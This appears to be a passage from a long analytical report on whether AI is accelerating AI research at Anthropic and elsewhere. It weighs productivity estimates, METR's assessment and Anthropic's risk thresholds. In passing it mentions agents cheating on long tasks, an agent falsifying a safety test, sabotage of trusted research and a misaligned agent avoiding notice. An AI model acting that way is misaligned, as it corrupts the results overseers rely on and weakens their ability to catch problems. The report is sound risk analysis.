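Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI could become far more capable through better software on existing chips. They are replying to sceptics, who often say that an intelligence explosion would require AI to design and build better chips, which takes years.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much AI progress could speed up if a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years' worth of progress would then happen within a year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. They call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

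In their typical case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which they expect to make software progress about eight times as fast. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, a year at that speed would amount to four years of overall progress, even with no further acceleration. Their median values are *r* = 1.2 and, by implication, *b* = 0.25, so each doubling would at first raise the growth rate by only about 3.5 percent. Showing that *r* is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out runaway acceleration, but progress could still be very fast for a year.

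Their value for *r* depends heavily on judgment. They start from a study of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this figure to 4, mainly because better software also makes models more capable, and then cut it to 1.2 for reasons that include fixed computing power. The last of these cuts subtracts 0.5 because ideas become harder to find. If they had subtracted 1 instead, their median would have been 0.7, and a typical loop would have slowed from the start. Ho and Whitfill (2025) conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing estimates give substantial weight to values above 1 but rest on weak data and badly specified models.

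In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in computing power or human staff. Their test multiplies three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much those improvements add to AI's capabilities, and how much gains in capability add to research effort. If the product is above 1, this feedback loop sustains an acceleration.

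Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that a one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the product to reach 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, so the product is roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, productivity rose by only about 4 percent a point.

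An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, though. If the fourfold figure is right but the first eight points raised productivity by only 10 percent in total, the last eight must have raised it by an average of more than 17 percent each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

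The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite a newer estimate of tenfold. Changing that figure alone would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would then pass the test if the fourfold figure were right. This comparison is imperfect because the newer estimate covers more than the original training of models and research effort has probably grown faster too, but it shows how easily the result could change.

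### Computing power and experiments

The most common objection to the idea of a software explosion is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If AI researchers produced ten times as many ideas but the company could not run more experiments than before, it could not test most of those ideas right away.

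Better algorithms could make experiments need less computing power, so the same chips could run more of them. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Davidson and Houlden still allow for a bottleneck. In their simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, partly because people working in parallel get in one another's way. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies that speed by 5.5. Together, the two changes provide 900 times as much labour and make progress about 15 times as fast.

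That is already a large reduction, but the calculation assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some missing computing power. If it can't beyond a certain point, adding more AI researchers would achieve almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu, two of the economists on Cunningham's team, tried in 2025 to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on doing research in parallel could also delay an explosion, even after AI does all the research.

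Training time might also limit how fast the loop can run, if each new model needs months of training. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs. This is right, but any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model. If training becomes four times as efficient, a developer can make the same model in three weeks instead of twelve, or use the full twelve weeks to make a better one. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some of the gains go into faster training, and their broad conclusion still held.

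A harder problem is that some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past progress brought larger gains at large scales. A company whose computing power had stopped growing might discover excellent algorithms but lack the chips to use them. Davidson and Houlden cut *r* from 3 to 1.7 for a similar reason, but the correction is rough.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The run still costs $50.5 million, and further improvements to the cheaper process can save at most $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where it can easily check its own results, as in software and mathematics.

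Computing power would probably grow too, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. This feedback loop could add to the one in software, though it would be slower and would depend on power supplies, investors and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

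Forecasters have generally considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert put the chance that the growth of *effective compute* would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 percent. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. These forecasts predate the models released in 2026.

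### Power shifts that need no misalignment

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it is most concerned about major and lasting changes in the global balance of power. It gives the example of an authoritarian government that gains a self-reinforcing lead in AI and turns it into a lead in science, weapons and surveillance.

Faster research turns a short lead into a larger technological advantage. Suppose one country's AI research is six months behind another's. If both later do research ten times as fast, that six-month gap amounts to five years of progress at the normal pace. The leader might use those six months to develop cyberweapons that its rival has no defence against. The lead only needs to last long enough for the leader to do something that others can't reverse.

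Even aligned AI systems that follow every instruction can cause these harms if the wrong people give the instructions. Better alignment could make this danger worse, since a government planning to attack its neighbour would find AI that reliably obeyed it more useful than AI that sometimes pursued other aims.

Power could also shift within a country. If a company needs 1,000 researchers to build its most advanced model, any of them might object, resign or tell the press what it is doing. If AI did the research, the company might need only a few dozen people. Fewer people could then stop those in charge of the company, or of the government that controlled it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions.

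Rivals may catch up with the leader in AI research by copying its algorithms, which are easier to steal than factories. That would limit how long a lead lasts, but copying works less well if the leader's methods change every few weeks and few people understand them. Theft could also give a capable model to someone with fewer safeguards. A lead in software doesn't immediately provide more factories, soldiers or energy, so it is most dangerous in fields such as hacking, where new software can be used almost at once.

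### Dangerous goals in systems that do the research

Anthropic's second concern is that AI could develop dangerous goals while doing most of the research in important fields. Anthropic describes the possible harm as unbounded, up to humanity losing control of civilisation. An agent that falsifies a safety test, as described earlier, mainly makes a later catastrophe more likely, whereas a system that runs a whole research programme might gain the means to cause one itself, because it could invent new technology and would already have access to it.

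Each model would also help to build the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a scenario in which models can fully improve themselves while people mostly oversee and check the work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, Anthropic warned that the occasional misalignment seen in current models could then become more common and harder to understand. Anthropic argued that the world should keep the option to slow or pause development.

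Faster AI research makes each new model riskier if it leaves people less time to check the model. Otherwise, it would only bring the same dangers sooner. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. With three months for testing, the developer finds 80 percent of these faults, so 1 percent of models go into use with an undetected fault. With two weeks, it finds 40 percent, so 3 percent do. Over six models, the chance that at least one goes into use with such a fault is about 6 percent with the longer tests and 17 percent with the shorter ones.

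The best reply to this concern is that a developer could use AI to speed up safety testing too. This would largely solve the problem if safety research accelerated as much as capabilities research. But AI makes the fastest progress on work with results that are easy to check, and it is much easier to confirm that a program runs faster than that a model has no dangerous aim. The developer would also have to trust the AI doing the safety work, which could itself be misaligned.

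### Laws and institutions that fall behind

Governments can't speed up in the same way. If a law takes two years to pass and AI research becomes three times as fast, the field will make six years of progress at the old pace before the law passes. Courts need time to hear cases, and voters may have to wait years for an election. Rapid change can also harm workers more than the same change spread over decades, because they have less time to retrain or move.

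In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them and from people's adoption of those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take a similarly long time, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence of safety. On this view, society would have time to respond even if laboratory progress were very fast.

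Many kinds of work would probably change slowly even if AI improved quickly. Better AI would not let a hospital replace its records system overnight or a drug company finish a five-year trial in a month. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities partly supports this view, since AI could get much better at improving algorithms while most of the economy changed little.

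AI can speed up AI research even if the rest of society is slow to adopt it. A developer can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes. Some ways of exercising power also need few adopters. For example, one government can use a new hacking tool without waiting for hospitals and banks to modernise. Slow adoption would therefore protect jobs and ordinary services better than it would protect the balance of power. It could even increase the danger if the public saw little change and governments had no reason to act while a few companies moved far ahead.

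### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that could do everything a large team of leading researchers does, or make such a team dramatically faster. The threshold applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. It is much harder to meet than the old AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would have met by replacing one junior researcher.

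Anthropic thinks the value at stake could be "a multiple" of that in any of its other threat models, including biological weapons and sabotage. It has not agreed on a probability, but considers harm on this scale at least plausible once AI can do nearly all the research in the key fields. It also expects automated research could bring enormous benefits, so preventing it would mean giving up a great deal.

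In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of the company's research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this rating, partly because it overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. The objection is strong. If AI did 80 percent of a project almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish five times as fast, even though AI could not complete it alone. Anthropic's own threshold also covers dramatic acceleration, so an argument about full automation addresses only part of it.

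Anthropic later reworded the threshold in more detail, as Mowshowitz notes in his commentary on the August report. More detail can make a threshold easier for outsiders to check. But changing the wording while models are approaching the threshold makes it harder to compare conclusions from one report to the next.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic rated the risk low and judged that its models still did not meet the threshold. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating as staying at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. The February report originally rated the risk "very low", but METR expected Anthropic to revise that report after the review, which may explain why the commentary describes the rating as unchanged.

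Anthropic's tests have also become less useful for deciding whether a model meets the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. A model that barely passes such a test may score almost the same as one that could run a whole research team, so Anthropic has to rely more on evidence of how fast its research is moving.

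## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and AI probably caused most of the increase. In informal polls that METR also looked at, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures can differ so much because they measure different things. Claims about AI speeding up AI research may refer to any of four quantities:

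- *Task ability* is what an agent can do by itself when somebody gives it a task.
- *Share of work* is how much of a company's research and engineering AI does.
- *Productivity* is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it.
- *Pace* is how quickly AI models improve. *AI-attributable acceleration* is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace, compared with the same effort without it.

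### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and an agent makes it ten times faster. A project that took 100 hours now takes 64, with 60 hours of other work and 4 of coding, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, she would be only about 1.7 times as productive. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic encountered this limit as Claude wrote more code and human review became the slowest step.

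Research would probably speed up by a factor of less than 1.6, because it also needs computing power for experiments. If progress grew only with the square root of research labour while computing power stayed the same, the tenfold gain on one task would raise the overall pace by only about 30 percent.

Automating a little more of the work can bring a much larger gain when AI already does most of it. If AI does 9 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job speeds up by only about 9 percent. But if AI already does 90 percent of the work at that speed and takes over another 9 percent, the overall speed-up rises from 5.3 times to 9.2 times. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then a sudden large one.

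### What agents can do alone

METR's best-known measure of task ability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says the horizon has recently been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Anthropic says models can "reliably" complete these tasks, which overstates a 50 percent success rate.

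The tasks are now too easy to measure the best models accurately. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the upper end of what its suite can measure. Without more tasks that take people weeks, METR can't tell whether a new model has a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

Anthropic's internal tests had the same problem. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of AI research tasks, just above the cutoff of 0.6. A score below the cutoff would have let Anthropic rule out that the model had reached the old AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic could therefore no longer use this test to rule out that the model could replace a junior researcher, though the score didn't show that it could.

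Models can still improve their scores on another Anthropic test. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the test's goal and scoring are fixed in advance, and Anthropic's engineers have presumably already made the easiest improvements to the code that trains its large models.

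How well AI chooses what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged Opus 4.5's choice better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had gone wrong, the 64 percent doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, although it also depends on Claude's judgments.

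OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed without help on tasks from the company's own researchers' work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

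These results help in judging OpenAI's September claim to have built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such a system can still be useful, but the time researchers spend helping it reduces the gain.

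In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures are hard to reconcile with that interpretation unless the two sets of tasks differ greatly.

AI systems have done worse in outside tests of whole research projects than in the companies' tests of single tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

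Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar test by Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Two papers and one training method are a tiny sample, and the tests set a high bar because the human methods were good enough to write up. They are still the best evidence that the companies' tests leave out something important.

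AI can already complete a whole research project, though to a much lower standard. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that produced a paper good enough to pass the first round of review at a machine learning workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests a reason for the difference. METR found that agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgment. It also found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, so raw success rates can be too high.

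### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

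Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has modelled why eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Suppose an engineer spends half her time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that work as before. Even instant coding could then at most double her output. If she merges eight times as much code, either she now does far less other work per line or she is writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

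Anthropic gives an example of such extra work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on this, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would exaggerate the benefit.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of the task from a general instruction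 while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

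Slightly lenient grading could inflate the index a lot. If the true share was 15 percent and the grader wrongly counted one in eight of the remaining tasks, the index would show about 26 percent. Lenient grading probably doesn't explain the whole rise since February, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. But the index measures reliance as well as ability, because the difference between AL3 and AL4 is partly how much direction people give. Staff could therefore also have raised it by supervising less closely.

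The 26 percent share also doesn't measure how much time AI saves. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none, researchers are about 1.35 times as productive. If supervising those tasks takes half as long as doing them did, researchers are about 1.15 times as productive. The gain could be larger in either case, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

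### What researchers gain

The most reliable way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to randomly assign tasks to be done with or without it. METR did this in a study published in July 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the developers used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the original study took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 percent less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind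 of experiment will become harder to run while its results become more important.

The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because most newer figures are self-reports. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a later estimate of 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

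METR treated those Slack polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The answers could be accurate for the work people had in mind. But if an agent makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, she is only about 1.8 times as productive overall.

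More usefully, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, giving up 40 percent of the staff is worthwhile only if agents make the remaining staff at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. This is much less than fourfold, perhaps because people think harder about a gain when they have to give something up for it. But the trade was hypothetical, and researchers may have been reluctant to imagine losing their colleagues.

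Anthropic also used its survey of 16 technical staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none thought it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives good reasons to trust the survey less than that result suggests. The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought there was a 45 percent chance of replacement within three months gave the same answer as someone who thought there was almost none.

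Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, so the accurate result is that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether to rule out the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 percent.

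### How fast models are improving

The pace of progress depends on productivity, computing power and how hard the remaining problems are, so even a perfect measure of productivity would not be enough to determine it. Researchers can try to measure the pace directly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The pace of improvement in released models has changed little recently. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The industry's progress had already sped up in 2024, when AI could do far less of the research.

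The speedup from Anthropic's internal models looks different. Webull reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it believed the speedup was less than twofold. In September it still found no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives later estimates: at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card, and about 1.9 times from METR. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer, unreleased models.

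METR's assessment is the most thorough so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

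METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Overall, METR judged the figure to be about 2 times, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

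METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including them would hide some of Anthropic's real progress. The index could also overstate the gain because its tasks are easy to check, and the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

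METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it has lasted so long. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025.

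That would mean AI has less than doubled the pace of progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, AI contributes 0.72. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, it makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Both figures leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a somewhat larger number.

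Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable for the details of training methods, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

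METR's estimate is still stronger than the earlier evidence, because the team that made it used non-public models and was not paid by Anthropic. It also went against expectations. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### From "very low" to a less confident "low"

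Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research has changed more slowly than these measurements.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Risk very low, because Opus 4.6 is far from automating research |
| May | METR | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence does not establish it |
| August | Anthropic | Risk low, with less confidence; research not yet twice as fast |
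| November | METR | Risk low in July, but the warning threshold may already have been crossed |

In May, METR agreed with the "very low" rating, but mostly for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's report alone. Evidence from public use is also unavailable for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

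Anthropic's clearest tests were saturated by August, so it based its "low" rating largely on judgments about how fast its research was moving. METR's November findings suggest that those judgments underestimated the speed or were soon out of date.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research depends partly on the wording. The July version, as summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

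Cotra's reading seems at least as plausible as Anthropic's. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below two, but the threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects, and METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The threshold works as an early warning, so it could have been crossed even if the risk in July was low. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

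The data are much weaker support for predictions of what comes next. METR measured a single change in the rate of progress, which can't show that the rate will keep rising. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If the pace instead stays at twice the old one, the next two years will bring as much progress as four years at the old pace. If it doubles again after a year, they will bring as much as six. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands against the threshold.

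## How do the two risks compare, and what evidence does each need?

The payroll company's most likely loss next year will come from an ordinary mistake by its agent, however fast AI research goes. A misaligned agent at an AI developer, or a sudden jump in AI capabilities, is less likely to hurt the company that soon but could do far more harm to everyone. The table splits the risk of relying on agents into two columns, one for an agent's mistakes and one for its aims, because each needs different evidence.

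| | Errors and dependence | Early misalignment | Accelerated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Mistakes at scale, shared models, less checking | An agent misuses access it already has | AI does much of the work of improving AI |
| Capability required | Low | Moderate, including some skill at avoiding notice | High across most of a research programme |
| Does it need misalignment? | No | Yes, though not a hidden goal | No, but misalignment makes it worse |
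| Size | Usually small, large if many systems fail together | Possibly catastrophic, mostly by making a later disaster likelier | Possibly catastrophic |
| Reversibility | Usually good, poorer once skills are gone | Good if someone notices early | Poor |
| Warning time | Long, because similar accidents come first | Possibly none | Months or years, and shrinking |
| Present evidence | Documented accidents, few rates | Unauthorised actions, no known hidden goal | A measured speed-up at one company |
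| Most useful safeguard | Backups, staged updates, practice without the agent | Narrow access and monitoring the agent can't alter | Agreed limits on pace |

Early misalignment would disappear if a developer could guarantee that its agents always did what users intended, by means those users would accept. Ordinary errors would remain, because an agent can misread a tax rule while trying to do what its user wants. A government could also still use a lead in AI against its rivals. Alignment research is therefore the natural remedy for early misalignment, but it addresses only some of the risks of accelerated research.

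A company can usually restore a database or correct a payslip, though it may need years to rebuild a team that can work without agents. Sabotage becomes harder to repair as more decisions rely on the tampered work. Accelerated research is the hardest to reverse, because even if a developer deletes a dangerous model, its rivals still know that the method worked.

The two risks differ just as much in how much warning they give. The deletion at Replit came nine months before the one at PocketOS, so other companies had time to check where they kept their backups. A capable misaligned agent would try to prevent any such warning. Accelerated research leaves a trend that people can measure, but measuring it takes time. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 11 weeks, and research moving at twice the old pace would make about 22 weeks' worth of progress in that time.

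### How the risks add up

Suppose a later catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent. Suppose also that successful sabotage has a probability of 1 percent and would raise the probability of the catastrophe by half, from 10 to 15 percent. Sabotage then adds

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points, for a total of 10.05 percent. The increase of a half is Anthropic's benchmark, and the other two numbers are invented.

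Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the result, so the most important input is the one people know least about. Each row of the next table varies one input across a range someone might defend and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | High value | Risk that sabotage adds, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of successful sabotage | 0.01% | 10% | 0.0005 to 0.5 |
| Probability of the later catastrophe | 1% | 50% | 0.005 to 0.25 |
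| Increase that sabotage causes | One tenth | Threefold rise | 0.01 to 0.2 |

The result varies a thousandfold depending on the probability of successful sabotage, which nobody has measured. But the total depends far more on the probability of the later catastrophe. Halving that probability would remove about 5 percentage points, while preventing all sabotage would remove 0.05. On these numbers, sabotage deserves attention mainly if people can reduce it with few resources or it is much more likely than 1 percent.

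Accelerated research could raise both probabilities. Suppose it raises the probability of the catastrophe from 10 to 15 percent, and the probability of successful sabotage from 1 to 3 percent because agents do more of the trusted work. Sabotage then adds about 0.23 percentage points, four and a half times as much as before, while the faster research directly adds 5 points.

Trusted work already links the two risks at Anthropic. By the company's own count, the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in about half a year. If the chance of tampering with each task stayed the same, that would mean at least 26 times as many opportunities. Faster progress also gives people less time to find the tampering. Suppose a company takes six months to discover a false safety result. If it trains a new model every six months, one model depends on that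 result. If it trains one every two months, three do.

Some safeguards help with both risks. A developer that makes people check agents' research more thoroughly will catch more sabotage and automate its research more slowly. Another reason to work on sabotage early, according to Anthropic, is that it provides experience with problems the company expects to meet again when AI does most of the research.

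### Why smaller harms can still come first

If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, adding 0.05 percentage points to its probability means 5,000 more expected deaths. If agents' mistakes in hospitals killed 1,000 people a year, they would reach that total in five years. But if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the same increase in probability means 4 million more expected deaths, which the hospital mistakes would take 4,000 years to match. The gap is even wider for someone who also counts the people who would otherwise have been born later.

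A hospital regulator could accept all of this and still address errors first. Its duty is to this year's patients, and it can count deaths from errors. The figure of 4 million depends on a guess, and it falls to 40,000 with the table's lowest value for successful sabotage. The regulator also knows ways to address errors, such as requiring a second approval before an agent changes a prescription, but it may have no comparable way to lower the chance of sabotage at an AI developer.

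### Counting errors

A useful record of errors would include *exposure* (the amount of work in which an error could have happened), the severity of each error, how long it went unnoticed, and whether other customers had the same failure that day. Researchers need the last item to estimate how correlated failures are across customers.

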